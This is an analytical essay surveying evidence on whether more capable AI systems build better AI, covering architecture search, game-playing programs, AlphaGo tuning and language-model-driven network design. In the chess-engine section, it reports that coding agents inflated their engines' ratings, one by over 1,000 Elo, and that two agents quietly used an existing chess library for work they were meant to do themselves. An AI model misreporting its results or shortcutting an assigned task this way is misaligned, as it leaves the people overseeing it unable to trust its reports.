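A more direct test of the argument is to remove the human knowledge from the search, and Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) came close to doing this in *AutoML-Zero*. Their program searched for complete learning algorithms, including the network itself. Each candidate was a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the correct answer. The candidates were built from 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number or taking a maximum. The researchers deliberately left out derivatives and anything specific to machine learning. Evolution started from empty programs and inserted, removed or altered instructions at random.

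Good designs in this space are extremely rare. Fitting a straight line to data is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, yet only about one random program in ten million matched a textbook method, even after the researchers restricted the search to the relevant operations. On other simple tasks, the figure was as low as one in 10¹². At that rate, 700 random draws would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. The search method did make a large difference here. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the easiest task, and its lead grew as the tasks got harder. Random search found nothing once the data followed a curve instead of a line.

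Evolution rediscovered some major ideas in machine learning. Given 100 related tasks and the operations that a two-layer neural network needs, it produced such a network along with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error. In a broader search, with most of the 65 operations available and tasks that required distinguishing two classes of CIFAR-10 pictures, it produced several techniques that researchers already used, including adding noise to the inputs, rescaling the size of each learning step and combining weights from different points in training. It also adapted programs to the training time available. When they had to learn quickly, the size of their learning steps decreased over time in all 30 runs, compared with 3 out of 30 when they had longer.

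AutoML-Zero's best evolved program distinguished two classes of pictures with 84.1% accuracy, against 82.2% for a simple hand-designed neural network and 77.7% for a linear method. NASNet, which came from a search space full of expert-designed parts, was 97.6% accurate on the same collection with all ten classes to choose from, a much harder task. AutoML-Zero didn't find convolution or batch normalisation (a way of stabilising training), both essential to the vision models of the time, because its simple language couldn't express them. Deeper networks were also hard to reach because, without loops, evolution had to discover every layer separately.

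The search used a lot of computation for what it found. The broader experiments ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days, and each core could test thousands of programs a second, which implies trillions of candidates. The search also still relied on human input. Real and colleagues chose the operations, the three-part structure and the practice tasks, and they had to study the winning programs by hand to understand them and adjust them for new data.

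AutoML-Zero therefore supports the view that the search space held most of the knowledge. Random choice nearly sufficed and the results were excellent when people supplied expert parts, but when they supplied only arithmetic, the search method mattered a great deal and the results were far behind those of human designers. This fits Drexler's concession that new search spaces would depend on human insight for some time. A program without general capability can improve a component, but in the impressive cases, people with broad knowledge had designed the search space. Classical architecture search can't show whether a more capable AI could design one itself.

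### Why better models did not produce better searchers

These programs produced thousands of improved networks, but did not get better at searching as a result. The networks were image classifiers, and labelling pictures doesn't help a program choose the next design to test. When NASNet outperformed the best human designs on ImageNet, the only thing its controller received from the result was one more reward.

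Controllers proposed better networks by the end of a search than at the beginning. But they only learned to favor certain designs within one search space, and each new search started with random controller weights. Evolution learned even less, since its rules for changing designs stayed fixed. ENAS had a limited form of feedback, because weights trained in one candidate helped the program evaluate the next. This reduced the compute needed for the search, but Adam and Lorraine found that it didn't make the controller better at judging designs.

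In one case, a search program designed a possible replacement for one of its own parts. Besides image networks, Zoph and Le's program designed a new recurrent cell, the repeating unit of a recurrent network. The cell beat the standard unit, the LSTM, on a test of text prediction, and it slightly improved a Google translation system when the researchers swapped it in without any tuning. The controller that designed the cell was itself made of LSTM units, so someone could have built the next controller from the new cell, had it design a still better one, and continued. But the controllers behind NASNet in 2017 and ENAS in 2018 were still LSTMs.

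Using a discovered recurrent cell in the controller probably wouldn't have improved the search much. A cell that predicts text better isn't necessarily better at choosing filter sizes, and the ENAS controller made so little use of its memory that improving the memory might have changed nothing. The search space also limited what any controller could achieve. If random search comes within half a point of the best design in the space, even an ideal controller can beat it by only that half point, so repeatedly improving the controller would almost immediately stop helping. More progress would have required a better search space, which the programs couldn't produce.

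The field did improve quickly, but the improvements came from researchers, who invented cells, weight sharing and the gradual blending that DARTS uses. Real and colleagues observe in the AutoML-Zero paper that better search spaces helped reduce the hardware needed for comparable experiments from hundreds of GPUs to one within two years. They also mention early attempts to find programs that improve themselves, and say that their work has similar goals but does not require a program to be able to work on itself.

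### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still develop classical methods. *CoRA-NAS* (September 2026) proposes another way to rank candidates with little compute before examining the best ones more closely. *Neural Architecture Search for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) reviews the use of architecture search for a family of image-generating networks. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that random search still often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget, because a network's performance usually depends on only a few of the available choices.

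Jeong and colleagues write that search methods have become steadily more efficient but still need a search space that experts build by hand and rebuild for each new task. They add that much of the research has stayed in a narrow setting because popular benchmarks provide precomputed results for small image networks of a standard type. Their own system uses a language model to build the search space, then runs AmoebaNet's evolutionary algorithm inside it. The evolutionary search cut the error on one image task from 45.1% to 38.7%, but on two of the 17 tasks it did not improve on the network that the language model had already designed.

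## Do game-playing programs get better when a more capable AI builds them?

Matches provide a clear score for game-playing programs, and very different kinds of systems have improved these programs. Some were narrow optimisers with no more general ability than an architecture search program, and others were language models. Since late 2025, a few studies have given several language models the same task of building a game-playing program.

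Most of these studies report Elo ratings, which place players on a scale based on their match results. If one player's rating is d higher than another's, its expected share of the points is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which is 64% for a lead of 100 and 91% for a lead of 400. Ratings from two groups of players are comparable only if some players belong to both.

### Tuning AlphaGo

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves using Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead routine guided by neural networks. Many settings control this search, such as how strongly to favour moves it has barely explored. DeepMind's engineers first tried to set these one at a time. Testing a single value required 1,000 games, which took 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six settings would have taken over eight days.

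Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, describe what replaced this. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts a win rate, with a margin of uncertainty, for every untested combination of settings θ. The program then tests the combination with the highest expected improvement:

EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f*, 0)]

Here f(θ) is the unknown win rate and f* is a target, usually the best result so far. Suppose f* is 60%. One combination has a predicted win rate of 61% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and another has 58% with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their expected improvements are about 1.1 and 2.3 points, so the program tries the second, which is probably worse but could be much better. The method also works with noisy results, so 50 games per combination were enough.

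In two rounds of development before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo with tuned search settings won 63.2% and 64.4% of games against its untuned self, gains of 94 and 103 Elo. With a tuned formula for dividing thinking time among moves, it won 66.5% of games against a version that spent 30 seconds on each move. The largest gains, of up to 300 Elo, were in fast versions of AlphaGo that played the games used to train the next networks. The best settings were often far from the hand-tuned ones, and some could not be found by changing one or two settings at a time.

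The optimiser used no knowledge of Go, and people had again chosen what it could vary. It had trouble tuning a formula that combined two ways of judging a position, because two of the settings had nearly interchangeable effects. The engineers noticed that all the good formulas gave nearly the same value around move 150, and rewrote the formula around that point. The optimiser also repeatedly gave less weight to one of the two methods, fast random playouts, and the team eventually dropped playouts in AlphaGo Zero, the next major version. The tuning contributed to that change, but only because people interpreted the results.

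### Self-play

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against themselves. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) describes the loop. At each turn, the network assigns probabilities to the possible moves, and a tree search improves on them by looking ahead. The network is then trained to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. A better network improves the next search, which produces better games to learn from. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, lists AlphaGo Zero's settings, including 25,000 games per cycle and a rule that a new network had to win 55% of its games to replace the old one. Those settings were chosen by Bayesian optimisation and reused for AlphaZero.

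Self-play still produces very strong specialist programs. A program described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) competed in an online strategy game on a ladder with 14,616 players, and came first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped with its deployment.

AlphaZero learns through a feedback loop in which the system that improves also generates the training data. But only the network's weights change. People wrote the search, the training procedure and the network's layout, and these stay the same however strong the player becomes. Millions of games make AlphaZero much better at choosing moves without making it any better at designing a game-playing program, so its progress is weak evidence about whether more capable AI systems are better at designing AI.

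### Learning rules found by machine

A learning procedure is a more fundamental component than search settings, because it can train players for many games. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the learning rule determines how experience changes the program's behaviour. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes an automated search for such a rule. A population of learners played many games using the current rule, and the system used their experience to improve it. The search covered how a learner updates its choice of actions and its predictions, without people specifying what the predictions should be about. According to Google DeepMind's project page, some of these predictions came to indicate upcoming large rewards and how varied the learner's future choices would be.

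The resulting rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the standard summary measure for Atari games, higher than any human-designed rule. According to notes on the paper, it also worked on three unfamiliar benchmarks, ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, and a second rule, discovered using more varied games, performed even better. Like NASNet, Disco57 is a counterexample to the dependence reading, though it is a general learning method rather than a single network. The improvement came from more computation and more varied games, in a system that could not have read any of the games' instructions.

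Language models can do similar work. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has a language model propose changes to code and keeps the better versions, to rewrite two methods for games with hidden information, such as poker. One, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards actions that would have done better in earlier games. The other, PSRO, builds up a population of strategies that respond to one another. AlphaEvolve gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the code of an existing version and prompted it to make the method less exploitable, so that a perfectly informed opponent would gain less against the resulting strategy. It then tested each new version on a few small games.

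The search produced VAD-CFR, which adjusts how quickly it forgets old regrets based on how volatile they are. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of the work, reports that the algorithms found by the search outperformed the best existing ones. Here the designer was a language model with broad knowledge of programming and mathematics, and it produced code that a researcher can read. But the experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether a stronger one would have found a better algorithm.

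### Playing a game and building a player

A language model can play chess by reading the position and naming a move, but it usually does so badly. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the best model it rated, OpenAI's o3, at about 758 Elo, far below a human master, let alone a specialised chess engine. Newer models play better, though not in the order that their general capability would suggest. In November 2026 Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, compared 39 models on Game Arena, a platform where models play one another. In chess, Gemini 4 Carbon was rated 1648, GPT-6 Astra 1437 and Claude Fable 5.2 1315, even though Fable 5.2 is five points above GPT-6 Astra on the ECI. (These ratings set the weakest model at 0, so they can't be compared with human ones.)

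Models do much better when they write a program to play for them. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build chess engines in 17 programming languages without giving them any chess knowledge. The best of the 34 engines, written in Java, reached 2096 Elo, the level of a very strong club player, and the typical engine was between 1400 and 1700. The agents' models were newer than o3, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 1,300 points. An engine can examine thousands or millions of positions a second, and the agents knew how to write the standard search methods that use this speed.

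A chess engine's strength depends so much on its speed that it is a poor measure of design skill when the programming language varies. An agent translated the Java engine into Rust, a fast language, and COBOL, a much slower one for this purpose. Although the design was the same, the Rust version reached 1922 Elo and the COBOL version 1404. Engines that agents built separately in the same language could also differ by hundreds of points. Acher and Jézéquel therefore don't draw causal conclusions, and their results can't be used to rank the models as designers.

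Most agents overestimated the strength of their engines, typically by 200 to 400 points. One agent claimed a rating of 2481 for an engine that independent tests put at 1403. The agents had played too few test games, with too little time per move, and they used the same estimates to decide which changes to keep and when to stop. In two cases, an agent also used an existing chess library for part of the work it was supposed to do itself.

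A cleaner comparison between playing and building uses the same model for both. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five random games. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the position and recognises when the game is over. Automatic tests checked this program against the recorded games, and when it failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. A standard tree search then used the finished program to look ahead, running 1,000 simulations before each move.

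This combination matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of ten games, including three of the four that the researchers had invented so that the model couldn't have seen them in training. One of the nine, gin rummy, is weak evidence that the program was good. It predicted only about three-quarters of the steps correctly, and it did well mainly because Gemini played so poorly on its own, often forfeiting.

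In the five games without hidden information, the model's program played about as well as the same search using the true rules. A more capable model couldn't have written better rules, since these were already right. It might have written better code for judging positions, but adding such code made a clear difference in only a few cases, such as one side of a bargaining game. Most of the program's strength came from the human-written search, much as most of NASNet's came from its human-designed search space.

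A follow-up, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), found that a program may pass the accuracy tests and still play badly. Those tests come from random games, which may never reach the situations where a rarely used rule determines who wins.

### CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models on the same building tasks. In each tournament, two models each maintain a program that plays a game, called an arena. A tournament lasts 15 rounds. In each round, the models have up to 30 turns to edit their programs, the programs play each other many times, and both models receive the logs. Apart from the logs, the models carry over only what they wrote in their files. Each pair of models played ten tournaments in each of six arenas, for a total of 1,680. The arenas include poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which small programs compete for control of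 a simulated computer's memory.

| Model | Overall Elo | Core War | Poker | RobotRumble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1641 | 1248 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1199 | 1599 | 1293 |
| o3 | 1343 | 1348 | 1277 | 1309 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | 1339 | 1233 | 1361 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | 926 | 1429 | 1092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | 1043 | 978 | 1044 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | 1170 | 886 | 1016 |
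| Qwen3-Coder | 952 | 929 | 945 | 1057 |

The overall ranking broadly follows general capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 166 points above its predecessor, and GPT-5 is 160 points above its smaller sibling. With gaps of that size, the higher-rated model is expected to win about 72% of tournaments. But GPT-5 is only 17 points above the older o3.

Results in single arenas are less regular. Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead in Core War but fourth in poker, where GPT-5 mini beats it by a wide margin. The median rank correlation between two arenas is 0.66 over all 15 pairs, not far below the 0.73 that Epoch AI found between benchmarks. That is fairly high for models that all date from 2025, since years of general progress can't have produced the agreement. There seems to be a common skill at building these programs, though the correlation is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight models.

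The comparison with human programmers is harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against an expert's RobotRumble program. The researchers later built ladders of human programs, numbered from weakest to strongest. A model starts with the weakest program's code and improves it until it beats the next opponent, then carries the improved code up the ladder. GPT-5 mini beat number 57 of 58 in RobotRumble and number 260 of 264 in Core War. No model reached the top of either ladder, but GPT-5 mini came much closer than Sonnet 4.5's result would suggest.

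The ladders also nearly reverse the models' tournament order. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 54 and 233, GPT-5 reached 51 and 201, and Sonnet 4.5, the overall tournament winner, reached 43 and 205. Yang, Lieret and colleagues call the two rankings broadly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with these four results. Part of the reversal may be chance, because a climb ends as soon as a model loses the last round against an opponent, and each figure is the best of five attempts. Still, if the order of four models depends this much on the contest format, a single ranking is weak evidence that more capable models are better designers.

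The logs show that most models made changes that nothing in their analysis or tests supported. Even Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in only 56% of rounds, and after losing one round, it won the next less than a third of the time, compared with 71% overall. But careful work didn't reliably lead to success. o3 came third even though it made unsupported changes in almost 80% of rounds and tested only about a fifth of them. Giving three of the models a different scaffold with more tools moved them by at most two places on the ladders, so their tools probably weren't holding them back.

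### Newer models against human programs

In February 2026, *ProxyWar*, another tournament of model-written programs, left open whether language models could outperform hand-made players in complex games. By October, language models had done so in several such games. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, tested seven models on 12 games from an annual programming competition at Tsinghua University, against 1,920 programs written by human contestants. Each agent could request 128 test matches against opponents of its choice and 16 evaluations against the whole field. The researchers ran each model three times on each game and reported the median.

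| Model | Games in which it ranked first | Median rank over 12 games | Rank in AntWar2, the game with the longest rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 5 |
| OpenAI's GPT model | 4 | 5 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 2 | 4.5 | 25 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 1 | 24.5 | 31 |

Opus 5.5 has a clear lead and LongCat 2.0 is clearly last, but the five models in between are hard to separate. Their order depends on the measure: the GPT model tied for second in number of first places but did worst of all in AntWar2. Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and the others in Codex, so some of its lead may come from the scaffold. Runs ended when they reached first place, so we can't tell how much further the best models could have gone in easy games such as Rollman, a maze chase where all seven came first.

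Models differed more when the rules were complicated. At least one agent came first in five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions, but in only one of the other six. This fits the idea that general capability matters more when the task is less tightly specified, though longer rules may also require more work within the same budget.

The improvements required some understanding of the game. In Dorado, players mine gold, recruit heroes and attack each other's bases. GLM-5.3's program started at rank 41 and reached rank 14, partly because the model noticed that sending several heroes to one mine brings in no extra gold. Concentrating upgrades on two heroes then raised the program to rank 3, and a more cautious rule for counterattacks raised it to rank 2. Bayesian optimisation could have adjusted numbers in this program, but only after someone had thought of building it around two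 heroes.

More attempts at the same task helped much less. When the researchers tripled GLM-5.3's budget in four games where it had fallen short, its best program stayed the same in two and improved modestly in the other two, without reaching first place in any. In one of these games, a unit tactics game called Miracle, new information seemed to help more than a larger budget. GLM-5.3 had stalled at rank 26 while studying its own matches, and tripling the budget took it to rank 19. A separate run on the original budget, which studied matches between human-written programs, reached rank 15.

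## Do more capable language models build better vision models?

Programs with no general ability have designed excellent image classifiers, but people first had to define the sets of possible designs that those programs searched. A language model can take over part of that work, because it can write the code for a new network and its training text includes much of the research on network design. If general capability helps an AI improve vision models, the effect should be easiest to see in that work. Almost every recent language model tested has produced a good starting design. Only some have reliably built a usable search space around it, or added a new idea to a program that others had already optimised heavily.

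### From proposing designs to writing them

A language model can propose designs from a space that people have defined, rewrite the code of existing designs, or define the space itself. In *Can GPT-4 Perform Neural Architecture Search?*, Zheng, Su and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the first and most limited of these jobs. In their method, GENIUS, they describe the permitted designs in plain text and GPT-4 proposes one. A separate program trains the proposed network and sends its accuracy back to GPT-4 with a request for a better design. The cycle runs ten times.

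GPT-4's best design from each run ranked between 8th and 61st on a benchmark of 6,561 designs with known accuracies. The best of ten random draws would rank about 600th on average, so GPT-4 did much better than chance. But it did not clearly beat specialised search programs. In NAS-Bench-201, a standard space of 15,625 designs, its networks averaged 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes), against 73.5% for the best specialised methods. In a much larger space for ImageNet, it reached 77.8%, 0.2 points ahead of the best competitor in the same size class.

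Zheng and colleagues warned that they did not know what GPT-4's training data contained. The data might have included these benchmarks, in which case GPT-4 was searching "from memory" rather than working out how to improve a design. The same problem affects much newer comparisons.

*EvoPrompting* (Chen, Dohan and So, 2023) has a language model write the network's code. The prompt contains two existing networks, each labelled with its size and accuracy, followed by a label for a new network with 90% of the smaller one's size and 102% of the more accurate one's accuracy. The model writes code to go with that label, a program trains the resulting network, and the best networks become the examples for the next round. Over ten rounds the model wrote 1,600 candidates, some of which were smaller and more accurate than human designs on a simple digit-recognition test. Without this evolutionary loop,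 the same model designed networks poorly.

GENIUS and EvoPrompting each used one language model, so neither can show whether a better one would have designed better networks. Researchers have since applied the approach beyond vision. In *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, for example, Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 11 agents to look for alternatives to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models.

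### Changing only the size of the language model

The simplest test of capability is to replace the language model and keep the rest of the search the same. *Structuring Open-Ended NAS* (Sakuma, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models from one family. In its system, FairNAD, a language model collects design ideas from research papers, sorts them by the part of the network they concern, and applies them to the code of existing networks. With Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, the search reached 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100. With Qwen3-32B, which is eight times larger, it reached 78.3% and found good designs earlier.

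That is a gain of 1.7 points from using a much larger model. The best accuracy available in NAS-Bench-201 is close to 73.5%. At face value, letting even the small model write new code added about 3 points, nearly twice the gain from replacing it with the large one. The comparison is rough, though, because the setups differ in other ways.

Sakuma and colleagues also defined the top two levels of FairNAD's classification by hand, because ideas taken straight from papers followed research fashions. In an unsorted collection from earlier work, about 70% of the ideas for extracting image features concerned attention, the central mechanism of Transformers. FairNAD corrects for this by sampling evenly across categories. The larger model therefore did better within a procedure that already compensated for one of its likely weaknesses.

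*LM-Searcher* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that larger language models gave consistently better results. The method represents each network as a string of digits, such as 333123, in which each digit stands for one operation. The language model receives a list of strings with their accuracies and picks the most promising of ten new ones. The digits don't show what the operations do, so the model can't use knowledge of vision research. Larger models probably do better because they are better at recognizing patterns in the list.

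General capability did not guarantee success even at this narrow task. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-4o found good designs in a simple CIFAR-10 space but failed to beat random search in a larger space of image-generating networks. Their own searcher was a much smaller model they had trained specifically for the task.

Size is an imperfect measure of general capability, but the two usually rise together within a family of models from the same generation. These results therefore support the view that more capable language models build better vision models, without the usual problem that newer models are better at everything. FairNAD compares only two sizes, however, so it can't show whether gains flatten or steepen as capability rises.

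### Building the search space

The system that Jeong and colleagues published in July 2026, AgentNAS, gives the language model more responsibility. Earlier systems had the language model both widen the space of possible designs and search it, so it was hard to tell which job it did well. AgentNAS separates the two:

1. The language model examines the data and proposes networks, up to eight at a time, with settings for training them. A program trains each one briefly and reports the results. After at most 160 networks, the best becomes the starting design.
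2. The language model divides the starting design into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative parts for each. With every slot full, this gives 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible networks.
3. A conventional evolutionary algorithm tests up to 160 combinations of these parts, with no further help from the language model.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, the starting design for CIFAR-100 was 83.3% accurate, and the evolutionary search raised this to 84.5%. The expert design supplied with the benchmark reached 80.6%, and a version of DARTS reached 76.0%. Across 17 varied tasks, the full system beat the best published result on 11, and the starting designs alone beat it on 10.

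Jeong and colleagues then replaced individual stages to see what each contributed. One test task, CIFARTile, shows four CIFAR-10 pictures in a grid and asks how many different classes appear. ResNet-18, a standard human-designed network, scored 47.1%. When the language model built a search space around ResNet-18, evolution found a network that scored 78.0%. When the language model instead used the same number of tests to design its own network, that network scored 88.8%, and searching around it raised the score to 91.5%. Both uses of the language model improved accuracy, but designing the network contributed more than building the search space.

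Random search did well here too. It reached 88.7% on CIFARTile after 160 tests in the space that the language model had built, but only 30.9% after 1,000 tests in a very general space from earlier work. Random search and evolution each did better on three of the six tasks. As in the classical studies, most of the quality came from the search space, but this time a language model had built it, a job that Drexler had expected people to keep for some time. People still wrote the instructions, the rules for making slots and the tests.

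Better training settings explain only a small part of these gains. When Jeong and colleagues kept the language model's first CIFARTile network and let the model adjust only the training settings, accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.8%. When the model could also change the network, accuracy reached 88.8% with the same number of tests. On some tasks, however, the final networks depended heavily on their training settings. One such task, Spherical, uses CIFAR-100 pictures that are projected onto a sphere and rotated. The best network's accuracy on it fell from 61.3% to 41.2% when the researchers retrained the network with a standard recipe.

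The language model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off, so it was less useful for searching once it had found a good design. On several tasks, switching at that point to evolution, a narrow search program, produced a better network than using the same budget for more proposals. Evolution can test combinations of parts systematically, whereas the language model tends to produce another complete design.

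### Five language models compared

Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS on six tasks with five language models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights. The table gives the published accuracies for three of them. The first figure in each pair is for the language model's starting design, and the second is for the best new network that evolution found in the space built around that design.

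| Task | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFARTile (count the classes in four pictures) | 88.8% → 91.5% | 88.2% → 90.4% | 88.9% → 76.7% |
| Spherical (distorted pictures) | 54.9% → 61.3% | 53.0% → 55.2% | 57.8% → 57.4% |
| Chesseract (predict a chess result from the board) | 66.2% → 68.6% | 62.5% → 63.9% | 62.0% → 66.2% |
| NinaPro (recognise gestures from muscle signals) | 91.7% → 92.0% | 92.3% → 92.3% | 91.2% → 89.8% |
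| Language (identify the language of encoded words) | 99.2% → 99.5% | 97.8% → 97.6% | 97.6% → 47.1% |

The quality of the starting designs doesn't rise with general capability. Qwen3.6, the smallest of the three models, had the best one on both picture tasks. But the differences between models are too small to show that quality falls with capability, because they are no larger than the differences between repeated runs of Sonnet 4.6. Across ten runs, the accuracy of Sonnet's starting designs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points on CIFARTile and 4.0 points on Spherical. On all five tasks in the table, every model's starting design is within 1.3 standard deviations of Sonnet's ten-run average.

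The table has only one run of each model, so it could easily miss a real difference of a few points. If one model's designs were truly 2 points better on CIFARTile, researchers would need more than 30 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The results show that all three models can design reasonable networks, but one run each is too few to show that the designs are equally good.

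The second figures differ more. Evolution improved on Sonnet's starting design in all five rows and on GPT-5.4's in three, but on Qwen3.6's only in Chesseract. In CIFARTile and Language, Qwen3.6 had filled some of the slots with defective parts, and the networks built from them were far worse than its starting design. On the sixth task, predicting fluid flow, Haiku's search spaces for one starting design repeatedly failed the automatic checks, so evolution could not begin. The researchers conclude that building a usable search space requires a minimum level of capability.

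The practical damage would be smaller than these large drops, because anyone using the system could keep the starting design. AgentNAS leaves that design out of the second figure so that a failed search is visible. Qwen3.6's failure on Language would waste the search budget but would not reduce accuracy to 47%.

It is also unclear which ability Qwen3.6 and Haiku lacked. Defining a search space requires judging which parts of a network are worth varying and writing more than a hundred pieces of code that work together. Unreliable programming could easily produce defective parts. If so, the threshold is real but mainly reflects coding ability, and a weaker model with better automatic checks might get past it.

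One case does look like a difference in judgment. All three Claude models chose the same kind of network for the fluid task, one that processes the data as a combination of waves, but evolution improved only Opus's version. Sonnet's alternatives all preserved the most important operation in the original design, which left evolution with nothing useful to change. Opus had included a simpler replacement for that operation, and evolution selected it. This is consistent with more capable models building better search spaces, but it is a single example.

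Broad knowledge did not always help. Jeong and colleagues hid what the data represented in some tasks, then repeated four of those tasks with this information included. Accuracy rose from 97.6% to 99.1% on a task that requires adding three handwritten digits and from 96.5% to 99.0% on a similar task with multiplication, but it fell from 68.6% to 64.7% on Chesseract. In the logs, when the model knew that the data came from chess, it skipped the broad comparison of methods it had made when the task was hidden and went straight to a design based on what it knew about chess. This may explain the drop, but the drop is only slightly larger than the normal variation between runs, so it may be partly due to chance.

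### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

A speedrun starts with a program that skilled people have already improved for years, whereas the models in AgentNAS started from nothing and competed mostly with little-studied baselines. Howard (2018), in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, describes an early contest, Stanford's DAWNBench, in which entrants competed to train a classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as fast as possible. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, published a program for the same task called airbench, and a later version took 2.59 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor. The startup Hiverge then cut the record to 1.98 seconds. Fortune (2025) describes Hiverge as a company that builds AI for designing algorithms, so AI may have helped set the record that later models had to beat.

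In 2026 Fulcrum Research, which is developing a benchmark for AI R&D, asked Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to train the classifier even faster. It first gave each model Hiverge's program. Each model had five runs of up to 100 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The models could write and run code but had no internet access.

Fable 5 cut the time from 1.978 to 1.828 seconds in its best run, a 7.6% improvement. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum gave them the older airbench program instead. They made that faster mainly by shortening the training and adjusting its settings.

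Agents in a sister contest, which requires 96% accuracy, also made progress mainly by adjusting settings. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that they cut the time by 4.6%, from 26.36 to 25.15 seconds. They shortened training, made larger learning steps and removed most of the accuracy checks used only for logging. When one faster version narrowly missed the required accuracy, they fixed it by making the learning steps reach full size sooner. These changes are useful, but a narrow optimiser like the one that tuned AlphaGo could have found much of this once someone had listed the settings.

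### How smaller pictures save time

Fable's main improvement, progressive resizing, changes the training procedure more substantially. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels. Fable's program first shrinks them to 24 by 24, switches to 28 by 28 after a few passes through the training set, and uses the full size for the rest of the run.

Because an image network's filters slide across the whole picture, its cost is roughly proportional to the number of pixels. A 24-by-24 picture has 576 pixels, 56% of the 1,024 in the original, and a 28-by-28 picture has 77%. Suppose a program normally makes nine passes at full size. If it makes three passes at each of the three sizes, the total cost is equivalent to about 7.0 full-size passes. Small pictures contain less detail, so the network may then need another full-size pass to reach 94%. That brings the total to 8.0, which is still 11% less than nine. (The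 division into three equal parts is invented, and real processors don't speed up exactly in proportion to the pixels.)

MosaicML's *Progressive Image Resizing*, the documentation for a training library, explains the benefit the same way. The technique can slightly reduce accuracy for a given number of training steps, but the early steps are so much faster that there is time for extra ones. Progressive resizing was already common in ImageNet speedruns, and MosaicML had tried it on CIFAR-10 with a different network, but it had not appeared in the public series of CIFAR-10 speedruns. Fable's contribution was therefore to recognise that a known technique would help in a program that lacked it, and to make it work.

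Fable used some form of the technique in four of its five runs. Opus and GPT-5.5 mentioned it but never tested it. In one run, Opus listed it among several ideas and then wrongly stated that the fastest versions of airbench already did something similar. Since all three models could produce the idea, the difference probably came from how they chose which ideas to test, and in Opus's case from a mistake about what others had done, rather than from their knowledge of vision research. This supports the view that the less tightly specified parts of design draw on general judgment, although the evidence comes from one technique in one contest.

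### Why similar gains hid different results

The timing program used during the runs recorded almost the same percentage gain for all three models. It measured longer times than the public record, partly because it timed the training differently. The final times in the table come from applying each gain to its starting time.

| Model | Starting program | Starting time in the runs | Measured gain | Approximate final time | Confirmed gain over Hiverge's record |
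|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Hiverge | 2.16 s | 22.0% | 1.7 s | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | airbench | 3.7 s | 22.9% | 2.9 s | None |
| GPT-5.5 | airbench | 3.7 s | 23.4% | 2.8 s | None |

The percentage gains can't be used to rank the designers because they were measured from different baselines. GPT-5.5 had the largest gain and Fable the smallest, but GPT-5.5 and Opus started with a much slower program, and even their improved versions were slower than the one Fable started with. A 20% gain is easier to find in a program with obvious inefficiencies than in one where other people have already removed them.

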